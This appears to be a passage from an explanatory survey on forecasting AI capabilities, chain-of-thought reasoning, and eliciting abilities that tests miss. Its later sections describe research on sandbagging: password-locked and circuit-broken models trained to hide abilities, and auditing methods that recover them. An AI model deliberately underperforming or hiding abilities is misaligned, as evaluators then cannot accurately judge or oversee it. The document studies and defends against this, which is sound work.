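Using saved copies of a model with 3 billion weights, Snell and colleagues correctly predicted the point at which larger models in the family had begun to do better than chance. They could predict this point when it lay at 4.3 times the computation used to train the saved copies for the MMLU exams, 3.9 times for the GSM8K maths problems, 2.3 times for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA. They also forecast that Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest of which had 70 billion weights, would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion weights, but no Llama 2 model larger than 70 billion existed to test this. They called their range "far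 short" of the thousandfold that OpenAI had managed for HumanEval, where the small models could already solve some problems.

They don't know why the method works, or whether fine-tuning brings out a latent ability or speeds up the learning of a new one.

### Warning signs during training

A developer could also watch for signs inside a model while it trains. Howe (2026) tried this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* with the ability to continue a repeated string, which Baherwani and colleagues had studied in Pythia models. A model with this ability predicts "seven" after "blue" if "blue seven" appeared earlier in the text. To learn this ability, a model usually first forms an attention head that attends to the previous token and records, at "seven", that "blue" came before it.

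Howe trained 30 networks that differed only in their random seed, and they gained the ability after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The previous-token head crossed a set threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, which is about 15 percent of the training up to that point. The order in which the networks crossed the threshold almost perfectly matched the order in which they gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977). The training loss ranked the networks equally well, but only 50 steps before they gained the ability. Forecast intervals 300 steps wide contained the true time in all 15 held-out runs. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on a wider network, where it was right in 10 of 10 runs, and on a different artificial language, where it was right in 9 of 10.

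To measure false alarms, Howe also trained networks that were blocked from gaining the ability, for example by training text that contained no repetition. The rule gave no false alarms until Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. It then gave a false alarm in all ten blocked runs. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early improvement in copying. Halving the size of the training updates more than doubled the warning time, so Howe stopped using the fixed 975 steps and instead predicted that the ability would arrive at about 1.19 times the step at which the signal appeared. This prediction held in all five runs of a further test.

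These networks had two layers, learned artificial languages and ran on a single consumer graphics card. Researchers already knew which internal change comes before this ability, but they don't know this for most of the abilities that worry people. A company training a frontier model has one run to watch and no set of blocked runs for measuring false alarms. The experiment is good evidence that an early warning can exist, but a company would have to find the right signal for each ability before it could use such a warning.

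*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes similar work on forecasting a model's tendencies. Internal features associated with a model's persona can predict whether fine-tuning will produce emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data makes a model behave badly in a much wider range of situations.

### People forecasting the best score

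In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score was 50.3 percent, compared with a forecast of 12.7 percent. On MMLU it was about 68 percent, compared with a forecast of 57.1 percent. The forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. Progress in recognising actions in videos was somewhat faster than they had expected, and progress on images altered to fool a classifier was somewhat slower.

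The forecast of 12.7 percent on MATH was unlucky as well as wrong. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7 percent to 50.3 percent on the day the forecast came due. If Minerva had been released a day later, the forecast would have looked too optimistic. But the same forecasters hadn't expected a score above 50 percent until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly high. The contest's website also limited how much uncertainty people could express, but that can't fully explain the error. Steinhardt had paid another group, who faced no such limit, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3 percent by then.

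Some forecasts were more accurate the next year. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reports scores of 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 on MMLU, both well within the ranges Steinhardt had published a year earlier. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt, while the contest's forecasters were again far off on MMLU. In a separate tournament, AI experts seemed to do better than "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records), but the questions were about 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt could judge the forecasts only indirectly. Two benchmark results are too few to rank the forecasters with confidence.

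One commenter had stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public. The best published score on a given date depends on budgets, new methods, release dates and what a model of a given size can do. Outsiders can be surprised by a result the developer has already measured. They can also correctly guess when a record will be set without knowing anything about the model that will set it.

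In 2025 the AI Digest surveyed people's forecasts of AI progress over the year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which analyses the results, many papers call progress fast, but few people say exactly how fast it has been or whether anyone predicted it. The survey also helps track whether automating AI research will lead to a surge in capabilities, and so to a range of risks.

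In 2026, AI moved faster in mathematics than at least one close observer had expected. In mid-January, that observer, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), posted on the blog about five months before the year ended, describes AI proving dozens of obscure theorems. The blogger at first considered the journal prediction clearly wrong, then found the case more ambiguous. By early March, a forecast of how long a software task AI could complete half the time already looked too cautious.

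### How far ahead forecasts reach

Developers can forecast loss best, provided that they keep the training method the same and tune their small models carefully. OpenAI has forecast it for a model trained with up to 10,000 times as much computation as the small models it used for the forecast. Developers have also forecast scores on selected coding problems for models trained with up to 1,000 times as much computation. Forecasts of test scores are much less dependable in general, and they require small models that already do better than chance. For a named ability that the available models don't yet show, the fine-tuning method can forecast models trained with about two to four times as much computation, and warnings during training have predicted only one simple ability, in small networks. Some human forecasts of records a year ahead have been about right, and one was too low by a factor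 of four.

No method forecasts abilities that nobody has named, because each one needs something to measure, such as HumanEval's problems, a few hundred examples for fine-tuning or a known attention head. Ruan and colleagues' three numbers might help, because if most scores depend on a few general abilities, scores on a task invented next year may depend on them too. But they found this pattern in tests that people had already chosen to write. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers can't yet tell whether new prediction methods will make emerging capabilities easier to forecast.

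## Step-by-step prompting and the late discovery of reasoning ability

OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 in 2020 by asking it directly for answers. Soon after outsiders got access, some found that it could solve problems it usually got wrong if they led it through the steps. They hadn't changed its weights, so whatever ability they found was already there when OpenAI tested it. Companies now train models to write out steps without being told to, and researchers disagree about how much this training adds to what the models could already do.

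### Arithmetic with a wise wolf

GPT-3 mostly failed at multiplication when it had to give the answer immediately. In July 2020, according to *NN Inner Monologue* by the writer Gwern Branwen, AI Dungeon players and early OpenAI customers got around this by writing a dialogue in which a fictional character solved the problem one step at a time. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* on Branwen's website lists some of the first examples, including two Twitter posts from 17 July by a user called kleptid. Others come from the anonymous message board 4chan, where players did arithmetic with Holo the Wise Wolf, an anime character.

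Zachary Robertson published long extracts from such conversations in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020). To get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, Robertson used one copy of it to take the first number off the list and another to keep a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, it correctly gave totals of 9, 12, 16 and 21. It had more trouble with larger numbers, and gave 455 + 38 as 483 because it hadn't carried the 1. After Robertson pointed this out, it got 278 + 56 and 245 + 76 right, but then carried a 1 when it shouldn't have and gave 115 + 23 as 1,241.

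This is weak evidence that GPT-3 could reason, since Robertson had divided up the task and corrected the mistakes. One reader commented that the most impressive demonstrations would tend to be those where it was hardest to see how much work the human was doing.

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (early 2021), Reynolds and McDonell credited Robertson and kleptid and tried to do without the human guide. They stated a problem and added a sentence such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They argued that GPT-3 had already learned many procedures, so a prompt only had to indicate which one to use.

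Their numerical evidence came from translation. A prompt that just named the two languages, with a colon after each, scored 33.3 on a standard measure of translation quality. A prompt in OpenAI's style with ten worked examples scored 27.9 on the same model. OpenAI had reached 38.3 with 64 examples, so examples could help, but its score of 22.4 with no examples had clearly understated the model's ability.

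Reynolds and McDonell gave no scores for step-by-step prompts, and GPT-3 got one of their examples wrong. They asked for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x × x. The answer is 81, since f(3) is 9 and f(9) is 81. GPT-3 wrote 27, then correctly worked out that f(3) is 9, but still concluded that the answer was 27. They warn in the paper that once a model has given a verdict, any reasoning that follows only rationalises it.

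### Scratchpads

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues tested the idea quantitatively in *Show Your Work* (2021) by having Google's language models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. Given 29 + 57, a model without a scratchpad has to produce 86 at once. With one, it adds 9 and 7, writes 6 and carries 1, then adds 2, 5 and the carried 1, and writes 8 before giving 86.

They first fine-tuned models of up to a billion weights on 100,000 sums of one- to eight-digit numbers. Even the largest model couldn't solve the task without a scratchpad. With one, models above a certain size could, and they also had some success with nine- and ten-digit numbers, which the training sums did not include. Since fine-tuning may have taught the models to add, the tests that used only a prompt are better evidence of what they could already do. In the table, "polynomials" means evaluating an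 expression such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, and "programs" means predicting what a short, randomly generated Python program will return.

| Task and method | Weights | Answer only | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, four examples in the prompt | 137 billion | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials, fine-tuned | 8 billion | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Programs, three examples in the prompt | 137 billion | 11% | 26.5% |
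| Programs, fine-tuned | 137 billion | 20% | 41.5% |

The 26.5 percent score depends on a change to the scoring. The rules required the model to end with a variable called "output", but it kept using the variable's earlier name, v0. Under the original rule it would have scored about zero, even though the value was often right. A tester who saw only that score would have concluded that the scratchpad had destroyed the ability.

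Scratchpads didn't always help. When Nye and colleagues fine-tuned the large model on 374 human-written programming tasks, it predicted 5 percent of the results correctly with a scratchpad and 10 percent without. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* describes a test of 100 sums for each number length, in which GPT-3 seemed at first to gain nothing from the written steps.

### Eight examples, then one sentence

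In January 2022, Jason Wei, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked examples in ordinary English in the prompt and did no fine-tuning. In one illustration, the prompt begins with a solved problem about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3. It then asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.

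| | Ordinary prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Solution shown for Roger's problem | 11 | Roger starts with 5; two cans of 3 make 6; 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Model's answer about the apples | 27 | 23 − 20 = 3; 3 + 6 = 9 |

With eight examples that showed the reasoning steps, the largest PaLM model solved 56.9 percent of the GSM8K word problems, compared with 17.9 percent when the examples gave only answers. A version of GPT-3 improved from 15.6 to 46.9 percent. The previous record of 55 percent was set by a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on similar problems, with a second model checking its solutions.

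In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues removed the eight solved problems, which might still teach a model something, and just added "Let's think step by step" before each answer. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K, and from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems. They also tried other sentences on MultiArith. Accuracy was 72.2 percent with Reynolds and McDonell's sentence about splitting the problem into steps, and 18.8 percent with "Don't think. Just feel."

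This is much stronger evidence than the 2020 conversations. The sentence is the same for every problem and contains no information about any of them, so the model must have supplied the method itself. However, Kojima and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The original model might not have responded so strongly.

### Tasks that had looked out of reach

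In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested step-by-step prompting on 23 BIG-Bench tasks on which no earlier language model had beaten the average human rater. The tasks, now known as BIG-Bench Hard, include tracking objects as people swap them and working out who is telling the truth. Earlier tests had asked models only for answers. Suzgun and colleagues put three solved examples in each prompt, either with the reasoning written out or with only the answers.

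When the examples in the prompt gave only answers, PaLM beat the average rater on 6 of the 23 tasks, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, on 5. When the examples included reasoning, PaLM beat the raters on 10 and Codex on 17. Codex's average score rose from 56.6 to 73.9 percent, while the raters averaged 67.7. Some of these models were newer than the ones that had originally failed, which explains the few successes without reasoning but not the gains from adding it, because each comparison used the same model twice. Reasoning didn't help on every task, and Codex got worse at judging what had caused an event.

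On several of the tasks, larger models scored no better than smaller ones when they gave only answers, but scores rose in the largest models when they wrote out their reasoning. Branwen calls this "hidden scaling". Critics in the debate over emergence had shown that a scoring rule can create a sudden jump in scores, and these results show that a prompt can also hide improvement. Someone who extrapolated from the flat scores would have predicted continued failure from models that could already do the task.

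Gwern (2020) had made CSET's point to GPT-3's users on 17 July 2020, the day of kleptid's posts: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A wrong answer shows only that the model failed with that prompt, scoring rule and number of attempts.

Some failures are better evidence than others that a model lacks an ability, even though there is always another prompt to try. A failure on BIG-Bench Hard was weak evidence when testers had tried only one format, which left no room for working. It would have been stronger if the model had still failed after testers let it write out steps, tried several wordings, and read its wrong answers to see where they went wrong. To judge a failure, readers need to know what the testers tried as well as the score.

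### Why writing the steps helps

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. GPT-3, for example, passes its input through 96 layers to produce each one. If the first token has to be the answer, the whole solution must be computed in one pass through those layers, however hard the problem is. If the model first writes 50 tokens of working, it makes 51 passes, and each pass can use the tokens already written. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). Under certain assumptions about numerical precision, a model with a fixed number of layers can't solve some problems in one pass but can solve them if it writes enough intermediate steps.

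The written steps also serve as memory. In the sum 29 + 57, the model can look back at the carried 1 instead of keeping it in its internal state. Nye and colleagues add that each written token is one definite symbol, which helps stop small numerical errors from building up over a long calculation. Easier steps also help because the chances of success on each step multiply, as they do for the symbols of a long answer. In an example from *NN Inner Monologue*, raising the success rate on each of five steps from 90 to 99 percent raises the success rate on the whole problem from about 59 to 95 percent. Small models may gain so little from writing out steps because they get too many of them wrong.

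Wei, Wang and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone would improve answers. They had models write a row of dots before the answer, about as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, and this did no better than answering directly. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. So the content of the steps mattered, and they had to come before the answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Jacob Pfau and colleagues, 2024) later showed that models can learn to use meaningless dots for hidden computation on some artificial problems, but only with training designed for the purpose.

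The steps a model writes may not match how it gets its answer. Melanie Mitchell, who has criticized how AI researchers use the word "emergence", makes this point in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), though she agrees that reasoning text improves results. For example, Claude described carrying the 1 in an addition that it had in fact done along two parallel paths. Steps can also be wrong. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a scratchpad stores results without checking whether each step follows from the last, and that long scratchpads become hard for a model to use reliably.

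GPT-3 didn't write out steps unprompted, even though they helped a great deal. Branwen's explanation is that it imitated its training text, in which people rarely show their working. A model that predicts what usually follows a question will therefore tend to answer at once, even if working through the problem first would make its answer more accurate.

### Reasoning without a prompt for it

Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou tested this explanation in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024). They gave models questions with no examples and no request for steps, and changed only how they picked the output. The usual method, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely next token. Wang and Zhou instead started a separate answer from each of the ten most likely first tokens and used greedy decoding after that.

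In one of their questions, someone has 3 apples, the person's father has 2 more than that, and the model has to say how many they have together. The most likely opening for the model's answer led straight to the wrong total, 5. After some of the less likely openings, the model wrote that the father has 5 apples and that 3 + 5 = 8.

To choose among the ten continuations without knowing the right answer, they measured the model's confidence in each answer by how far the probability of the answer's tokens exceeded that of the runners-up. Models tended to be more confident in an answer when they had reasoned before giving it. Picking the answer with the highest confidence raised the large PaLM 2 model's score on GSM8K from 34.8 to 63.2 percent, close to the 67.8 percent of a version that Google had trained to follow instructions. The score of Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, rose from 9.9 to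 25.1 percent.

The input didn't mention steps, so the prompt can't have taught the models to write them. Step-by-step reasoning was already among the pre-trained models' likely outputs, though not the most likely one. The method worked less well on artificial tasks that took many steps, where the models rarely wrote a correct solution unless examples showed them how.

### From discovery to design

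Developers soon started to train on what users had found. *NN Inner Monologue* reports that by 2023, training on step-by-step text written by models was standard and produced large gains. OpenAI went further with o1, released in September 2024. It trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of output that succeed more likely. The model learned to write a long chain of thought before its answer. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training.

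OpenAI kept its method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in January 2025. To make one model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a pre-trained model and, without giving it examples of reasoning, rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in a marked place. During training, its score on the same contest rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to recheck its work without being told to.

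DeepSeek presented the rechecking as a behavior that arose in training. Zichen Liu and colleagues then examined the pre-trained model in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and found that it sometimes did this even before DeepSeek trained it to reason.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Yang Yue and colleagues made this into a general question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and gave each of them many attempts at every problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem on a share p of its attempts, then

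$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

In practice researchers don't know p, so they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how likely a random selection of k of them is to include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

A hypothetical example shows why the number of attempts matters. Before training, the model solves problem A on 30 percent of its attempts and problem B on 2 percent. After training, it is very good at A but no longer solves B.

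| | A | B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

With one attempt the trained model looks three times as good. With 128 attempts the untrained model solves nearly twice as much.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, using open models with up to 32 billion weights. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, and narrows the range of problems it can solve. But training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning widened that range.

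Some of the base models' correct answers could be lucky guesses. Every answer in the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64 percent chance of finding the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found at least one correct line of reasoning for most of those problems. They also got similar results in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. But Xumeng Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), counted an attempt only if another language model judged the reasoning correct as well as the answer. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems even with many attempts.

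Researchers at Nvidia challenged the conclusion more directly in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. The original had already learned from R1's written reasoning, so it wasn't a raw pre-trained model, but the comparison still shows that reinforcement learning led to solutions that repeated attempts hadn't found.

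The two results are compatible. Rewarding correct answers can't teach a model anything from a problem it never solves, because there is no success to reinforce. Short training on one kind of problem will therefore mostly strengthen what already works. In longer training, progress on easier problems can help the model start solving harder ones, and after enough rounds of this it may solve problems that the original model would almost never have solved.

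Other work has looked for the ability without relying on thousands of attempts. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Aayush Karan and Yilun Du chose a base model's output with a more elaborate method that favours answers likely as a whole. With no training, this method came close to the results of reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat them on the HumanEval programming problems. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Jake Ward and colleagues found an internal pattern in a base model that, when strengthened, made the reasoning version go back and correct itself but had no such effect in the base model. Training had apparently put an existing pattern to a new use, which doesn't fully support either side of the dispute.

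Two 2026 papers support the view that much of the ability comes from pre-training. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model with several billion weights to 91 percent on GSM8K by adjusting only 13 numbers. Thirteen numbers can't store much mathematics, so training must mainly have changed how the model used what it already knew. But GSM8K is easy by current standards, and the starting model could already follow instructions. Gan and Isola's *Neural Thickets* reports that versions of a model specialised in different tasks lie densely around its pre-trained weights, so small changes to the weights are enough to reach them.

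All these experiments used open models much smaller than the frontier models of their time, and none shows what the far longer training runs at leading companies add. The distinction also matters less for safety than it may seem. Under the broad definition of capability, a model that solves a problem on 2 percent of its attempts can already solve it. Someone who can check solutions automatically, as with code, can run the model until one works, but someone who can't check them gets little from it and would get much more from a model that succeeds 95 percent of the time. A developer who tests the base model with a single attempt per problem could miss the ability, then see it appear after cheap further training.

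### What is left for the prompt to do

Asking a model to think step by step has lost most of its effect on models that already do so by default. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues tested this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), using difficult science questions and asking each one 25 times. The request raised the average scores of OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini by about 3 percent and lowered that of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 by about as much. These models also took 20 to 80 percent longer to respond. Models that don't reason step by step by default gained somewhat more on average, but some began to miss questions they had answered correctly without the request.

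The benefit had always depended on the task. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024), Zayne Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models. Step-by-step prompting helped a lot in mathematics and formal logic and little elsewhere. On the MMLU exams, up to 95 percent of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

Models still depend on step-by-step reasoning, even though users no longer have to ask for it. Woodruff and colleagues (2026) estimated that the limit for frontier models without a chain of thought is problems that take about three minutes, which the models solve half the time. To find a current model's best performance, a tester therefore has to vary how long it can reason and how many attempts it gets, as well as the wording of the question.

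## Experiments that measure how much ability testing misses

When a model fails an ordinary test, nobody can be sure whether it lacks the ability or the tester failed to elicit it. To measure how much tests miss, researchers have set up experiments in which they know what the model can do, or can at least show that its first score was too low.

### Why failures prove so little

A tester needs only one good prompt to prove that a model can translate French, but would have to rule out every reasonable prompt to prove that it can't. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) consider it reasonable to tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to paste in a French–English dictionary.

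Suppose 1 percent of prompts of some kind would bring out an ability. A tester who tries 300 of them at random has only about a 5 percent chance of missing it, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. After 300 failures, the tester can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of such prompts work. But this applies only to the kind of prompt the tester tried. A tester who tried 300 rewordings that all required an immediate answer would have missed the abilities that step-by-step prompting brought out in GPT-3.

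### Enhancements measured in training computation

One way to put a size on the gap is to improve a finished model's performance and ask how much extra training would have done the same. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the answer the compute-equivalent gain. If C is the computation that went into training the model, and C′ is what a model without the enhancement would need to reach the enhanced model's score, then

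$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Take few-shot prompting on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests. A GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights did better with worked examples in its prompt than the 175-billion model did without them. Both had trained on 300 billion tokens, and training takes roughly six operations per weight per token:

$$C \approx 6 \times (6.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{22}$$

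$$C' > 6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{23}$$

The gain is therefore more than 26. This figure is a lower bound because the small model beat the large one instead of matching it. On two other tests, the same calculation gave a gain of about 2.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training) | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
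| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | About 9 on GSM8K | None | Up to 10 times |
| Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and maths, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on maths problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
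| LATS, a program that has the model test and revise its work | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | 80 times |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The researchers estimated that the computing for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million. An enhancement at 0.1 percent of that would cost $50,000, which many more people can afford.

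Not all of these numbers measure ability that testers had missed. Toolformer uses a calculator for arithmetic that the model may never have been able to do itself. Gains from worked examples and chain of thought are clearer cases of missed ability, because these methods don't change the model's weights or add tools.

The numbers are also rough, and Davidson and colleagues trust the overall pattern more than any single figure. They ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who publish an enhancement tend to pick tests on which it does well. The chain-of-thought figure is probably too high, because the largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size, which made it easier to beat. The measure fails where extra training barely helps. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on the MATH problems, a fitted curve gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues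 thought some of these estimates were implausibly high.

### Small blue circles

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) tracked when an ability formed during training and when ordinary inputs began to reveal it. They trained networks to draw tiny pictures from a description of an object's colour and size. The training pictures showed large red, large blue and small red circles. The test was to draw a small blue circle, which the networks had never seen. A separate classifier judged the results.

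The researchers trained five networks that differed only in their random starting point. Given the ordinary description, some drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, and the others never did. The researchers then went back to saved copies of the networks and strengthened the part of the internal signal that represented blue. With this change, all five could draw the circles from about 6,000 steps. Asking for a bluer blue than the training data contained also worked from about the same point.

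The steering can't have supplied the whole ability to produce blue, because the same steering had failed on earlier copies. The researchers also took the part that reads the description from a fully trained network and put it into earlier copies. This also worked from around step 6,000, which suggests that the rest of training mostly taught the network to connect the description to something it could already draw. An ordinary test of a copy from step 7,000 would have missed the ability.

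The gap can be much longer than 2,000 steps. Park and colleagues also trained a network on photographs of celebrities, leaving out women in hats. Steering could get the network to produce a picture of a woman in a hat after about 500,000 steps, but an ordinary description still couldn't after 2 million. The experiments used small networks and simple combinations, and the researchers knew exactly which picture to look for. They only hypothesize that the result extends to large models.

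An ability can also fade before anyone tests for it. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning image models on names alone temporarily raised their scores on unfamiliar data, so a final model that scores poorly may have learned the ability and then lost it.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

Greenblatt and colleagues wanted to score elicitation methods against a known answer, so they trained models to hide abilities. A password-locked model answers as well as it can when the prompt contains a password, and imitates a much weaker model when it doesn't. For programming, they took a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights and had it imitate the poor answers of one with 1 billion. The score with the password shows what the model can do. Testers who don't have the password then try to reach that score, and their success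 is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score after elicitation} - \text{locked score}}{\text{score with password} - \text{locked score}}.$$

If a password-locked model scores 20 percent without its password and 60 percent with it, a method that raises the locked score to 50 percent has recovered three quarters of the hidden ability. Researchers also use password-locked models to prepare for AI systems that might withhold abilities on their own.

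On tasks with long answers, such as programs and worked maths solutions, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice MMLU exams took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest the exams needed more because a multiple-choice answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. Fine-tuning on one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password. Fine-tuning worked much less well when the examples came from a subject the researchers hadn't locked.

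The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on a mediocre model's answers did better than that model but often fell well short of their own best performance, no matter how many examples they got.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one. This recovered most of the programming ability. It did worse in maths, because the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution that training could reward.

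### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team made five models, two of them with locked abilities, and another team investigated them without knowing which two were locked. Prompting was very unreliable. The investigators tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses, but one locked model improved less than some ordinary models did. Fine-tuning on a single correct solution recovered the full hidden performance of both locked models.

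Fine-tuning sometimes recovered more than the full performance. On a set of computer-security puzzles, the password raised one model's score by 13 points, while fine-tuning raised it by about 35, or some 270 percent of the password's gain. Some ordinary models with nothing locked also gained 10 points on certain tests. This could happen in tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves in its one example. The investigators also kept whichever stage of the fine-tuning scored highest on the test, which would inflate the gains somewhat. Fine-tuning that corrects an underestimate of a model's ability can therefore go too far and produce an overestimate.

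Later work makes the comparison between prompting and fine-tuning less one-sided. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared five worked examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on four. The researchers hid abilities with passwords, instructions to answer badly, and "circuit-breaking", which trains a model to divert its internal activity.

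| Model and how its ability was hidden | Score with examples in the prompt | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, basic version, password | 58% | 28% |
| Mistral, instruction-following version, password | 51% | 18% |
| Mistral, basic version, circuit-breaking | 27% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B, told to answer badly | 73% | 64% |
| Mistral-24B, told to answer badly | 16% | 68% |

Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points over five runs for Qwen3-32B. Four examples were probably too few, because all these tests were multiple-choice and Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of examples for such questions. A tester who used only one of the two methods would have badly underestimated some of these models.

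A third method edits a model's internal activity while it runs. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recorded the activity of password-locked models in their locked and unlocked states and found the direction along which the two differed. They then set the locked state to the unlocked value along that direction. This recovered 94 to 101 percent of the performance gap in eleven models, as much as fine-tuning did, and finding the direction took only two to five pairs of recordings. The method failed on models with circuit-breaking. It also needs recordings of the model using the ability, which testers won't have for an ability that nobody has seen.

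### Reporting effort and leaving a margin

When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, it tried to bring them out by fine-tuning the model on examples from an earlier Claude. Because Anthropic reported this method, Greenblatt and colleagues could point out a weakness in it. Their own experiments had shown that examples from a weaker model often leave part of an ability hidden.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published guidelines in 2024 under which testers refine their prompts and tools on one set of tasks and take the final score from another. The score should represent what people could plausibly get from the model with further enhancement, which may be well above its performance as delivered. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is similarly meant to keep testers from underestimating a model, and covers methods from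 careful prompts to outside tools.

Even thorough testers can't try enhancements that nobody has invented yet. METR (2024) therefore suggested adding a safety margin to test results to allow for later improvements by the developer or by outsiders who might steal the model's weights. To estimate roughly how large the margin should be, METR measured how much OpenAI's further training had improved agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

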